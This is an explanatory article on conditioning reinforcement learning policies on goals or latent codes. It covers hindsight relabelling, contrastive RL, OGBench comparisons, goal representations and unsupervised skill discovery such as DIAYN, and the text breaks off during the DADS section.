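# Conditioning reinforcement learning policies on goals and latent intentions: effects on generalisation and behavioural diversity

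## What does it mean to give a policy a goal or an intention?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training an agent, such as the software that controls a robot or plays a game, to make sequences of decisions. The agent acts, a reward function scores the outcome, and training makes the better-scoring actions more likely. In the textbook case, the agent learns one way of doing one task. A large branch of research gives the agent a second input alongside its view of the world, which may be a place to reach, a sentence, or a number that acquires its meaning during training. Researchers hope that a single network with such an input will handle goals that were not in its training, and that it will learn several distinct behaviours that a user could choose from.

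### States, actions, rewards and policies

At each time step the agent observes the *state* of its environment, s, and picks an *action*, a. The environment moves to a new state and returns a *reward*, r, which is just a number. The states, the actions, the rewards and the probabilities with which one state follows another together make up a Markov decision process, or MDP. The quantity to maximise is the *return*, the sum of all the rewards still to come:

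Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks rewards that arrive later. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99 and a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away but 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so discounting favours the quicker route.

A *policy*, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. It is now usually a neural network. Its *value function*, V(s), is the expected return from state s if the agent follows the policy. The action-value function, Q(s,a), is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy.

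Suppose a robot is in the middle of a room with four doors. If its designers reward it for leaving by the north door, the policy π(a|s) will learn to send it north every time. If the owner then wants it to use the east door, this policy has no input for specifying that. A conditioned policy, π(a|s,z), has such an input, z, so the same network in the same state can send the robot north under one value of z and east under another. One could include z in the state and have an ordinary policy again, but it is useful to keep them separate because s changes at every step, while z usually stays fixed for many steps and comes from outside the environment. In this literature, an "intention" is a variable like z that persists and accounts for which behaviour appears, and the term does not imply a mental state.

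When z is a stated goal, it is usually written g, and the reward must depend on it too. In the simplest version, the agent earns 1 when s = g and 0 otherwise, so the same step can be right under one goal and useless under another. How broadly to define "goal" is a matter of convention. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) uses the common definition of a goal as an outcome that the agent should bring about by the end of its run. *VendiRL* (2025) counts any parameter of the reward function as a goal, which includes "keep walking backwards", a goal that no single state satisfies.

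*Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization* (Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three current definitions of "reaching" a goal state. Some researchers reward every visit to a goal that persists, some reward only being there at exactly step K, and some reward the first arrival within K steps. The paper proves that the best policy can differ between these definitions in the same environment. In its example, an agent can cross a river by jumping, which succeeds perhaps 8% of the time, or by taking a slower bridge. If the time allowed is too short for the bridge, only the jump can earn a reward. With more time, the bridge may well be better. Two success rates for "goal-reaching" therefore can't be compared without knowing which definition each one uses.

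### What the extra input can be, and who sets it

The most literal kind of goal is a target state, such as coordinates, a body pose, or a photograph of the finished job. A goal can also be an instruction in words. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026) writes the robot's policy as π(a|o,l), where o is what the cameras and joint sensors report and l is the text of the task. The input can also be a single number, the return the user wants. If a network is trained on recordings labelled with the return each one achieved, the user can then request a high return. Murphy lists this as reward-conditioned sequence modelling.

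Other inputs have no meaning that a person could read from them. A discrete code, for example, is an arbitrary label, such as a number from 1 to 4. A *skill* is whatever the policy does while the label is held fixed. An *option* is a skill plus a set of states where it may start and a rule for when it stops. The code then indicates which option is active.

A continuous vector is the most flexible form, and *BFM-Zero* shows why. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *BFM-Zero*, trained one policy for a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 controllable joints. Alongside the policy they trained a network B that turns any state into a vector. Every z defines a reward function of its own, and the policy under that z learns to maximise it. A user can then compute z in three ways:

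- For a pose to adopt, z is B applied to that pose.
- For a reward function r, z is the average of r(s)B(s) over a sample of stored states.
- For a motion to copy, z is the sum of B over the next few frames, recomputed as the motion goes on.

All three use the same policy network. *CrossBFM* (2026) uses essentially the same recipes to transfer one such space of behaviours to humanoids with different bodies.

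In all these cases a user supplies the request, but z can also come from other sources. In a two-level system, a higher-level policy receives the overall task and issues the next subtask to a lower-level policy. *π0.7* (2026), a general-purpose robot policy, receives such subtask instructions together with metadata about the episode and images of how the scene should look once the subtask is done. A separate model generates these images while the robot runs. In unsupervised training, z is often drawn at random. Modirshanechi and colleagues describe the standard arrangement, in which every code is equally likely and the policy must learn to behave differently for each. A fourth source is an *encoder*, a network that takes recorded behaviour as input and outputs the z that best accounts for it.

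The source of the code can change between training and use. A policy trained on random codes becomes a goal-reaching policy once someone adds a function f that maps each goal g to the code that best achieves it. The robot then follows π(a|s,f(g)).

These ideas developed separately. Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, treated the goal as an input that may change while the agent is running. The algorithm stored the expected number of steps from each state to each goal for each action, and after every step it could update the entries for all goals at once, an approach similar to later hindsight relabelling. In a companion paper, *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, Kaelbling reported that with changing goals this needed an order of magnitude less data than ordinary Q-learning, which learns action values for one reward function. *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, from the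 same period, had managers set subgoals for sub-managers and reward them for obeying, even where the subgoal was a mistake. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, gave options their standard definition. In their example, an option for opening a door may start wherever a door is present, its policy reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, and it stops when the door is open. Policies with learned latent codes followed in the late 2010s. Osa (2021), in *Motion Planning by Learning the Solution Manifold in Trajectory Optimization*, grouped options, codes and goals as ways of modelling diverse behaviour with one extra variable, and treated a goal as a latent variable that has a meaning.

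### Two senses of "latent"

A latent variable is normally one that is unlabelled in the data. Researchers who study conditioned policies use the term for two rather different things, and Osa uses it more loosely than most.

An intention can be an unrecorded cause of behaviour. Large datasets of robot behaviour come from many people doing many jobs, and often record only states and actions. In *Intention-Conditioned Flow Occupancy Models*, Zheng, Park and colleagues (2025) call the missing information the user's intention, and note that in practice it might have been a goal image or an instruction. Their encoder infers the intention, z, from a recorded state and action, and a second network uses z to predict which states the agent will visit later. This requires assuming that consecutive steps share one intention, which seems safe for most pairs of neighbouring steps but must fail when a person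 changes their mind.

The other is a code that has no meaning before training. Code 3, for example, acquires a meaning only because the training objective pushes the policy to behave differently under different codes.

Success therefore means something different in each case. When the intention is an unrecorded cause, researchers could in principle find out what each user was trying to do and check the inferred intention against it. An invented code has no right answer, so they can only judge whether the resulting behaviours are distinct and useful. The distinction blurs in practice because an encoder's output is also an invented vector. It may separate the recordings by user, speed or camera angle, and only a comparison with the true tasks would show which.

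### Variety and control

A policy can behave in many ways without anyone being able to choose among them. Two quantities from information theory keep these apart. The *entropy* of a variable measures how uncertain it is. For the door D by which the robot leaves,

H(D) = −Σ p(d) log₂ p(d),

in bits. Four equally likely doors give 2 bits, and a door that is certain gives 0. The *mutual information* between the code Z and the door is the amount by which knowing the code reduces that uncertainty:

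I(Z;D) = H(D) − H(D|Z).

Suppose there are four codes and each is equally likely.

| What the robot does | H(D) | H(D given Z) | I(Z;D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each code leads to its own door | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| It picks a door at random and ignores the code | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Each code leads to its own door 70% of the time, and to each other door 10% | 2 | 1.36 | 0.64 |
| Two codes lead north, two lead south | 1 | 0 | 1 |
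| Every code leads north | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The most important comparison is between the top two rows. Both robots use each door a quarter of the time, so counting exits would not distinguish them, but only the robot in the top row has diversity that a user can control. In the third row, a code that works 70% of the time carries less than a third of the information it could, which is less than the success rate might suggest.

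Mutual information is symmetric, so it also measures how well an observer who sees only the door could guess the code. Modirshanechi and colleagues similarly describe skill learning as training behaviours that an observer can tell apart. They connect it with *empowerment*, an older measure of control, which is the greatest mutual information an agent can achieve between its actions and the states that follow.

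The mutual information depends on which outcome one measures. If the four codes all send the robot to the north door but by four different paths, the code shares 0 bits with the door and 2 bits with the path. Mutual information also doesn't measure how good the behaviour is, so four codes that drive the robot into four different walls still score the maximum of 2 bits.

The same question applies to the individual actions of a goal-conditioned policy. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, point out that a policy given a goal as an input will not necessarily use it. They measure I(A;G|S), the information that the goal adds about the next action once the state is known. In the middle of the room, the goal determines which way to step. In a corridor leading up to the room, every goal requires the same step forward, so the goal adds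 no information and a policy that ignored it would still choose the right action.

### Kinds of generalisation

"Generalises to new goals" can describe at least five different tests, and the robot in the room could pass one and fail the next.

The simplest case is a new goal of a familiar kind, such as a fifth door in the same room or an instruction the robot has not heard before. Even this is difficult when the goal is given in words. According to *APT* (2026), current robot policies that take instructions perform well on the tasks they have seen but struggle with unseen instructions and with new combinations of familiar ones.

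For a robot that has practised only short trips, a *more distant goal* might be a door at the far end of the building. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Myers, Ji and Eysenbach, 2025) gives the strict definition. A policy generalises over the horizon if, whenever it is optimal for every start and goal less than some distance c apart, it is also optimal for every pair. The short trips must cover the whole building, so the definition does not apply to rooms the robot has never entered.

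In a *new combination*, the start and the goal are both familiar but their pairing is new. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, call success at this task stitching and distinguish two levels of it. In exact stitching, training includes trips from the start to some waypoint and from that waypoint to the goal. To test this, they train an agent on a grid to carry boxes between adjacent quarters of the board, then require it to carry them between diagonally opposite quarters. In generalised stitching, the pieces of experience share no waypoint, so the network has to connect them itself. To test this, they train the agent with some boxes already in place, then require it to move all of them.

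A *new reward* describes a task that no target state can express, such as leaving by any door while keeping off the wet floor. *BFM-Zero* can handle such tasks because its users can compute z from a reward function without retraining.

The last case is a *changed environment*, with dimmer lights, a heavier robot or a different floor plan. Murphy separates generalising across environments from generalising across states within one, and Myers and colleagues observe that most earlier work on generalisation in reinforcement learning dealt with altered appearances or physics. *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025) sorts existing test environments similarly, by whether the rewards, transitions, goals or states change. A goal input does little directly to help with a slippery floor, because "the east door" means the same thing on any surface.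 That robustness has to come from another part of training. Li and colleagues, for instance, randomly varied the simulated robot's masses and friction before putting the policy on a real robot.

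## How does a policy learn to reach whatever goal it is given?

Training a goal-conditioned policy π(a|s,g) uses the ordinary reinforcement learning objective, averaged over goals. Before each episode (one run of the task), the training program draws a goal g from some distribution p(g). The policy should maximise

J(π) = E[r(s₀,g) + γr(s₁,g) + γ²r(s₂,g) + …],

where the average covers the goals and the trajectories that the policy produces for them.

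A reward given only at the goal requires no knowledge of the task beyond a test for success, but until the agent happens to reach a goal, every action gets the same reward, so it learns almost nothing. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with a game. The state is a row of n bits, each action flips one bit, and the agent has n steps to match a random target row. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible rows. An agent that has not yet learned to use the target sees at most 41 of them in an episode, so its chance of hitting the target is at most about one in 27 billion. Bonuses for visiting new states don't help, because there are too many states to visit.

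### One value function for all goals

An agent can save effort if what it learns about one goal carries over to others. An earlier system called Horde learned a separate value function for each goal, which allowed no such sharing. In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) replaced the separate functions with a single network, V(s,g), that estimates the value of any state for any goal. In their preferred design, one half of the network turns the state into a vector φ(s), the other half turns the goal into a vector ψ(g), and the value is the dot product of the two.

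They trained the network in two stages. They first put the known values in a table with a row for each state and a column for each goal, and factorised the table to get a short vector for every row and column. They then trained one half of the network to output the state vectors and the other half to output the goal vectors. This was about ten times faster than training the whole network at once.

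In a small grid world with four rooms, Schaul and colleagues trained on goals in three rooms and tested on goals in the fourth. The resulting policy scored 24%, on a scale where random actions score 0% and optimal ones 100%, so what it learned in the three rooms transferred to the fourth, but not much. Held-out goals scattered among the training goals were easier.

In these grid-world tests the network had correct values to copy. An agent that learns from experience must usually *bootstrap*, which means updating each estimate towards the reward it just received plus its own estimate for the next state:

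Q(s,a,g) ← (1−α)Q(s,a,g) + α[r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′,g)],

where α is the size of the update. Schaul and colleagues found that this was prone to instability when the network also had to generalise over goals. It also does nothing about the missing signal, since bootstrapping can only spread rewards that the agent has already found.

### Learning from the goals it reached by accident

Andrychowicz and colleagues solved the missing-signal problem by changing the goal after the fact. An agent that fails to reach g has still reached some other state, and its trajectory is a perfectly good example of how to get there. Here is an episode with four bits, a start of 0000 and a target of 1111:

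| Step | State before | Bit flipped | State after | Reward if the goal is 1111 | Reward if the goal is 0011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0000 | 2nd | 0100 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0100 | 3rd | 0110 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0110 | 2nd | 0010 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 0010 | 4th | 0011 | −1 | 0 |

Under the original goal, all four steps count equally as failures. The algorithm stores them twice, once with that goal and once with the final state, 0011, in its place. In the second copy, step 4 succeeds. Bootstrapping then passes the value of that success back to the earlier steps, and later episodes supply other goals. With enough goals, the network can learn the general rule of flipping any bit that differs from the target. It can then reach targets it has never reached before.

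The relabelling is legitimate because the goal affects only which actions the agent picks, not what those actions do. Flipping the fourth bit of 0010 gives 0011 whatever the agent was trying to do. But the learning algorithm has to be *off-policy*, meaning it can learn from actions that its current policy would not have chosen. Relabelling also requires a way to compute, from any state, a goal that the state satisfies. Unlike Kaelbling's table-based method, it updates only a few goals per step, so it works with neural networks and with spaces too large for a table.

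Andrychowicz and colleagues found that a standard deep Q-learning agent could solve the bit-flipping game with at most 13 bits, or about 8,000 states. With relabelling, it easily solved the game with 50 bits, or about 10¹⁵ states. They also trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck to a spot beyond its reach, and pick up a box and hold it in the air. The base algorithm solved none of these tasks without relabelling and solved all three almost perfectly with it, although the arm started half of the pick-up episodes already holding the box. On a physical robot, the pick-up policy succeeded in 2 of 5 trials, and in 5 of 5 after retraining with noise added to the observations.

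The usual alternative is a *shaped* reward, which increases as the agent gets closer to the goal. Andrychowicz and colleagues tried simple distance-based rewards, but no agent trained with them solved any of the robot tasks, with or without relabelling. They noticed that such rewards penalise moving the box the wrong way, and that some agents learned not to touch it.

Replacement goals worked best when they were states that the agent reached later in the same episode, with four or eight relabelled copies for each original. More than eight reduced performance because too little of the original data was left. Vazaios (2025), in *Adaptable Hindsight Experience Replay for Search-Based Learning*, found something similar after adding relabelling to AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns by searching ahead through possible moves. The share of relabelled data affected performance more than anything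 else. The agent hardly learned when the share was too small, and its training became unstable when the share was too large. Training on distant replacement goals can also make a policy worse at reaching nearby ones.

Bit-flipping is a favourable case, since the agent can fix the bits in any order and no flip interferes with another. *Hindsight Expectation Maximization for Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared it with moving a point through K-dimensional space. Relabelling still worked with 50 bits, but the paper reports that performance on the moving-point task fell drastically as K grew.

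### Copying what led to the goal

Relabelled data also permit a much simpler method, *goal-conditioned behavioural cloning*, which uses no reward or value function. It trains the policy to make a recorded action aₜ more likely, given the state sₜ in which the agent took it and a state g that the agent reached later, by maximising log π(aₜ|sₜ,g).

The bit-flipping episode above shows the weakness of cloning. For the goal 0011, cloning would teach the policy to flip the second bit of 0000 because the agent did so on its way there, even though that flip was a mistake the agent undid two steps later. Q-learning can discover that another action is better, but cloning only averages over the recorded actions.

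Even so, the goal input can make a large difference. *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared methods on recordings of a simulated four-legged "ant" robot in mazes. In one medium-sized maze, cloning without a goal never succeeded, while goal-conditioned cloning succeeded 58% of the time. In a large maze, the figures were 0% and 32%.

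### Values from a classifier

Eysenbach and colleagues' method, *contrastive reinforcement learning*, keeps the simplicity of cloning but also learns values. It relies on a link between values and probabilities.

Suppose the agent is in state s, takes action a, and then follows its policy. The *occupancy measure* is the distribution of the states it will visit from then on, with later states counting for less:

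d(x|s,a) = (1−γ) Σₖ γᵏ⁻¹ P(sₜ₊ₖ = x | sₜ = s, aₜ = a), for k = 1, 2, 3, …

The factor 1−γ makes the weights add up to 1. With γ = 0.9, the next state has weight 0.1, the one after it 0.09, then 0.081, and so on. To draw a sample, one picks k at random with these weights and takes the agent's state k steps later.

Now let the reward depend on the state that each action leads to. The Q-value is the expected sum of the discounted rewards, and grouping that sum by state gives

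Q(s,a) = Σₖ γᵏ⁻¹ E[r(sₜ₊ₖ)] = Σₓ r(x) Σₖ γᵏ⁻¹ P(sₜ₊ₖ = x | sₜ = s, aₜ = a) = (1/(1−γ)) Σₓ d(x|s,a) r(x).

A Q-value is the average reward over the occupancy measure, multiplied by 1/(1−γ). If γ = 0.9 and the agent will spend 30% of its discounted future in states with a reward of 1 and the rest in states with a reward of 0, the Q-value is 0.3 × 10 = 3.

If the reward is 1 at g and 0 elsewhere, the sum has only one nonzero term, and Q(s,a,g) = d(g|s,a)/(1−γ). Learning the value of an action for a goal is then the same as estimating how likely the goal is among the states that follow. The agent receives this reward at every step it spends at the goal, so the reward favours policies that get there and stay.

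Estimating that probability directly is hard when states have many dimensions. Contrastive reinforcement learning trains a classifier instead. For each recorded pair (s,a), it draws a positive example, which is a state that came later in the same trajectory, and a negative example, which is a state from the future of some random pair. The classifier gives each example a score f(s,a,x) = φ(s,a)·ψ(x), and training raises the score of the positives and lowers that of the negatives. With equal numbers of each, the best possible score is

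f(s,a,x) = log [d(x|s,a) / p(x)],

where p(x) is how common x is among random future states.

For the robot in the room with four doors, suppose the spot outside the east door makes up 2% of random future states, 6% of the states that follow a step east, and 1% of those that follow a step west. The ideal score is then log 3 ≈ 1.1 for the step east and log 0.5 ≈ −0.7 for the step west. Since p(x) is the same for both actions, scores and Q-values rank them in the same order. The policy learns to choose the action with the highest score for its goal.

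The positive examples are relabelled goals, so in effect Eysenbach and colleagues turned relabelling from an add-on into a complete algorithm. But the recordings mix episodes in which the agent pursued many different goals, so the Q-value describes the average behaviour in the data, not a policy heading for g. Choosing actions by this Q-value improves the policy by one step, and further improvement requires new data. The paper proves that the improvement holds if one discards some of the training examples, although doing so sometimes made the results worse in practice.

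Contrastive reinforcement learning, with a cloning term added to keep the policy close to the recorded actions, beat goal-conditioned cloning in all six ant mazes. It reached 73% in the medium maze mentioned above and 49% in the large one. When the agent gathered its own data, contrastive reinforcement learning was the only method to solve the hardest robot-arm task, moving an object from one bin to another. But a method that modelled the future states directly did better in a simple ant maze where the goal was just a pair of coordinates.

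### OGBench

Researchers used to test such methods on different and often easy tasks, which made the results hard to compare. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) provides a common set of 85 datasets in 8 types of simulated environment. All of them test *offline* learning, in which the policy trains on fixed recordings without trying out actions itself. Each task has five test goals, and a method's score is its average success rate across them.

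The tasks test different abilities. Some mazes come only with recordings of short trips, which the policy must join. One maze has teleporters with random exits, one of which is a dead end. The longest humanoid maze takes up to 3,000 steps. In the manipulation tasks, a robot arm must rearrange cubes, or make a board match a pattern by pressing buttons that each switch the colours of their neighbours.

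The benchmark compares six methods. Two of them are goal-conditioned cloning and contrastive reinforcement learning. GCIVL and GCIQL learn values by bootstrapping, with a loss that gives more weight to the better outcomes in the data. QRL learns a value function that behaves like a distance. HIQL has two levels, one of which sets subgoals for the other. These are some of the success rates, in percent:

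| Task | Cloning | GCIVL | GCIQL | QRL | Contrastive | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, large maze | 29 | 45 | 34 | 86 | 39 | 58 |
| Point, maze of the same size with teleporters | 25 | 45 | 24 | 4 | 24 | 18 |
| Ant, large maze | 24 | 16 | 34 | 75 | 83 | 91 |
| Ant, large maze, short recordings only | 3 | 18 | 7 | 18 | 11 | 67 |
| Ant, large maze, camera images only | 4 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 84 | 53 |
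| Humanoid, giant maze | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 12 |
| Arm, two cubes | 1 | 36 | 40 | 1 | 10 | 6 |
| Arm, 3×3 button puzzle | 2 | 6 | 95 | 1 | 3 | 12 |

No method was best on every task. HIQL was strongest in most of the ant and humanoid mazes, but GCIQL was far ahead on the 3×3 puzzle. QRL's score fell from 86% to 4% once the maze had teleporters. Its training assumes that actions have predictable results, so it overestimates the chance of a lucky exit from a teleporter.

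Newer methods have improved on some of these 2024 results. For example, Zhou and colleagues report gains across 16 locomotion and manipulation environments, with the largest in tasks involving several objects. But these papers use different sets of tasks, so their results do not show which method is now best overall.

### What form should the goal take?

By default, a goal in OGBench is a complete state. For the ant, this includes the angle of every joint, but only the ant's position counts towards success, so the policy has to learn to ignore most of the goal. The benchmark therefore also offers a version in which the goal contains only the values that count towards success.

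Images add irrelevant detail, and how much this hurts performance depends on the method. In the large ant maze, contrastive reinforcement learning did as well from images as from exact states, while QRL's success rate fell from 75% to 0%. In the humanoid mazes, no method had a success rate above 1% from images.

Instructions in words leave out irrelevant detail, but they are harder to relabel because a person or model must first describe what the robot did. When goals are coordinates, the robot's final position can be used directly as the new goal.

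Another possibility is to learn a better description of the goal. *Dual Goal Representations* (Park, Mann and Levine, 2025) describes a goal by its distance from every state. In a corridor with four positions, A, B, C and D, the goal C becomes the list (2, 1, 0, 1), the number of steps to C from each position. In general, the representation of a goal g is the function that maps any state s to d*(s,g), the shortest travel time from s to g. The paper proves that this representation contains enough information to act optimally, and that two images of the same underlying situation get the same representation, however much irrelevant noise they contain.

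Large environments have too many states to list, so in practice Park and colleagues train a value function of the form ψ(s)·φ(g), as in a universal value function. They then give the vector φ(g) to a separate policy as its goal. On 13 OGBench tasks with GCIVL as the learning algorithm, this raised the average success rate from 34% to 41%. The gains were largest in manipulation tasks, such as one with two cubes, where the success rate rose from 35% to 60%. The success rate did not improve in the point mazes, and it fell from 47% to 31% in a task where the ant dribbles a ball.

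It also failed completely on the two button puzzles with camera images, where raw image goals gave 22% and 65%. A policy that receives raw images can overlay the goal on the current view and compare them pixel by pixel. With a learned representation, the network must process the goal image separately, and ordinary GCIVL also dropped to 0% when it had to process the goal this way.

Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, tested how much a perfect goal representation would help. They computed the exact distances, which is possible in a simulated maze, and gave them to the policy in place of the learned vector. They found no detectable difference in six of nine comparisons, while the exact distances did better in two and worse in one. When they corrupted the distances until far-away goals were ranked roughly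 in reverse, success in the large ant maze fell by only about 5 or 6 points.

A better description of the agent's own position did help. Sakib and colleagues added 256 numbers to the state, each the sine or cosine of a random combination of the agent's coordinates. These give the network very different inputs for nearby positions, which is useful when, for example, two points are close together but on opposite sides of a wall. GCIVL's success rate in the large ant maze rose from 32% to 84%, about the same as that of contrastive reinforcement learning in the table above. Some of the differences in that table may therefore reflect how well each method handles raw coordinates rather than goals.

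These findings are compatible with those of Park and colleagues, because Park and colleagues' gains came mostly from manipulation, which Sakib and colleagues did not test. Park and colleagues also showed that exact distances speed up learning in a simplified button puzzle, but in that experiment they used distances to describe both the state and the goal, so the improvement could have come from either.

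A third approach describes the goal relative to the agent. In *Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues (2026) give the policy the direction and distance from its current state to the goal, both measured in a vector space produced by contrastive learning. They argue that the only thing about the goal that affects the best action is the direction in which the remaining distance shrinks fastest. Early in training, the vectors for distant goals are unreliable, so the policy practises with directions to states it has already visited. The method beat ordinary contrastive reinforcement learning on most measures in nine environments, but failed on the ball-dribbling task.

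### Very deep networks

Most networks in reinforcement learning have only two to five layers, and earlier attempts to add more had brought little benefit. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) used contrastive reinforcement learning to train networks with up to 1,024 layers. They stabilised training with standard techniques from other fields, such as residual connections, which let each block of layers make a small correction to its input instead of replacing it.

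Networks of up to 64 layers scored 2 to 5 times higher than four-layer networks in robot-arm tasks, over 20 times higher in long ant mazes and over 50 times higher in some humanoid tasks. The score is the number of steps, out of 1,000, that the agent spends near its goal, so a fiftyfold gain is possible only where the four-layer network scored 20 or less.

The gains from depth often came in jumps. With 4 layers the humanoid fell or threw itself towards the goal, and with 16 it walked upright. In a maze with a wall, a 64-layer humanoid collapsed, but a 256-layer one learned to vault the wall. The learned values suggest one reason. In a winding ant maze, the 4-layer network gave high values to places close to the goal in a straight line, even if they were behind a wall. The 64-layer network's values rose along the corridors towards the goal.

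A deeper network might learn more from the same data, or it might just collect better data. To separate the two effects, Wang and colleagues had one network collect all the data while a deep and a shallow network learned from it. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one on data from a deep network, but both did badly on data from a shallow network. Depth therefore helped both in collecting data and in learning from it.

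The benefit seems specific to this kind of training. Methods that learn by bootstrapping, including those with hindsight relabelling, gained nothing from more than four layers. Goal-conditioned cloning gained somewhat from extra depth in robot-arm tasks. In preliminary tests on OGBench, where the agent cannot gather its own data, extra depth did little for contrastive reinforcement learning, and four layers often gave the best results.

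## How can a policy learn distinct behaviours when nobody names a goal?

A goal-conditioned policy needs goals to practise on. In a maze these can be positions, but for many robots it is unclear which states are worth reaching. *Unsupervised skill discovery* uses neither goals nor a task reward. At the start of each episode, the training program draws a random code z, say a number from 1 to 4, and holds it fixed. The policy π(a|s,z) acts, and a second network, the *discriminator*, estimates from the resulting states which code was in use. A better estimate gives the policy a higher reward, which pushes it to behave differently under each code.

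### A reward for recognisable behaviour

The quantity to maximise is the mutual information between the code Z and the states S that the policy visits:

I(S;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S) = E[log p(z|s) − log p(z)],

where the average covers the codes and the states visited under each. The program draws the codes itself, so it knows p(z). It doesn't know p(z|s), the true probability that an agent in state s is following code z, because that depends on how often every skill visits s. The discriminator's estimate, q(z|s), takes its place. This lowers the average by

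E[log p(z|s)] − E[log q(z|s)] = E[Σ_z p(z|s) log (p(z|s)/q(z|s))].

The right-hand side is an average *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and it is never negative. Therefore

I(S;Z) ≥ E[log q(z|s) − log p(z)].

This is a *variational lower bound* on the mutual information. Training the discriminator to predict the code brings the bound closer to the true value, and training the policy with the reward

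r = log q(z|s) − log p(z)

raises the bound itself. The two networks improve together.

In the room with four doors, each of the four codes has probability 0.25. If the robot ends up at the east door and the discriminator assigns 90% probability to the code the robot was following, the reward is log(0.9/0.25) ≈ 1.28 nats (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). If the discriminator is at chance, it assigns that code 25% and the reward is log 1 = 0. If it assigns only 10%, the reward is −0.92 nats. The reward can never exceed log 4 ≈ 1.39 nats, which is 2 bits.

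The average reward is only a lower bound on the mutual information because it falls short when the discriminator's probabilities are inaccurate. Suppose a noisier robot has codes that each lead to their own door 70% of the time and to each other door 10% of the time. An accurate discriminator gives 70% to the code that usually leads to the observed door and 10% to each of the others. The average reward is then 0.7 × log(0.7/0.25) + 0.3 × log(0.1/0.25) ≈ 0.45 nats, or 0.64 bits, which equals the mutual information calculated earlier for this robot. An overconfident discriminator, which gives 90% to the usual code and 3.3% to each of the others, yields an average of only 0.29 nats for the same behaviour.

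### Counting the places an agent can reach

Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, used this bound to find as many different options as an agent could carry out. Their discriminator used only the state in which an option ended, so two routes to the same place counted as one option. In a small grid world where random pushes disturbed 20% of the moves, the agent learned to reach a different patch of the grid for each of 30 codes.

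Earlier work on empowerment measured control using action sequences fixed in advance. Gregor and colleagues' options could react to what happened along the way, which matters a lot in a noisy world. An information of I nats corresponds to roughly eᴵ outcomes that an agent can reliably choose between. In a noisy 25×25 grid with four rooms, an agent using fixed sequences could choose between about 5 outcomes, compared with about 46 for an agent that could react as it moved.

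Training worked with linear functions and a few options, but failed with neural networks unless the researchers alternated between training the policy with the reward fixed and updating the reward with the policy fixed. The method also discouraged exploration. When the agent reached somewhere new, the discriminator had not been trained on that place and usually predicted the wrong code, so the agent received a low reward and learned not to go back.

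Gregor and colleagues therefore tried a version without separate codes, in which a second network receives the final observation and predicts each action that led to it. In the noise-free four-room grid, this agent walked straight through the narrow doors and reached 6.0 nats, or about 403 end points. In a 6×6 grid with three movable blocks, it reached 7.1 nats, or about 1,200 arrangements. But *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) shows that this version's reward is biased when the environment is random, so training reaches an inferior solution.

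### DIAYN

In *Diversity is All You Need* (2018), Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues made the idea work on simulated robots. Their algorithm, DIAYN, differs from its predecessor in three ways.

The discriminator scores every state, so the policy receives a reward at each step. The skills may still overlap for a while. In one test, the agent started in a corridor, where all its skills looked alike, and learned to walk out into a large room where they could diverge.

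DIAYN also keeps all the codes equally likely. Gregor and colleagues had let the program learn p(z), the distribution it draws codes from, so it drew the most recognisable skills more often. The other skills got less practice and fell further behind. Eysenbach and colleagues measured this effect with the effective number of skills, exp(H(Z)), which is 50 when 50 codes are equally likely. Learning p(z) cut that number about tenfold.

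Finally, each skill must act as randomly as it can while staying recognisable. The full objective is

H(Z) − H(Z|S) + H(A|S,Z),

and the last term rewards randomness in the actions A. A skill that moves erratically near another skill's territory will sometimes stray into it and become unrecognisable, so the skills have an incentive to keep their distance. In a square grid with two codes, dividing the grid into two equal halves comes very close to the optimum. Where a grid has a bottleneck, the objective favours putting the border there, because a short border leaves fewer places where the two skills can be confused.

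Without any task reward, a simulated two-legged "cheetah" learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. A one-legged hopper learned to balance, hop and dive. A simulated ant learned to walk in many curved paths, though never in a straight line. Some of the cheetah and hopper skills scored well on the standard running task, which the agents had never practised. Others scored terribly, as one would expect when training doesn't reward useful behaviour.

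Eysenbach and colleagues also used the discriminator to imitate demonstrations. Given a recording of states, they picked the skill code z with the highest total log q(z|s) over those states. The cheetah copied standing upright, flipping and falling on its face, but not a handstand, presumably because no skill resembled one.

### Skills with predictable results

A skill can be recognisable on average and still be unreliable, because the ant might end up in quite different places each time it uses the same code. Sharma, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills*, addressed this by training a network q(s′|s,z) to predict the next state from the current state and the code. Their algorithm, DADS, maximises

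I(S′;Z|S) = H(S′|S) − H(S′|S,Z).

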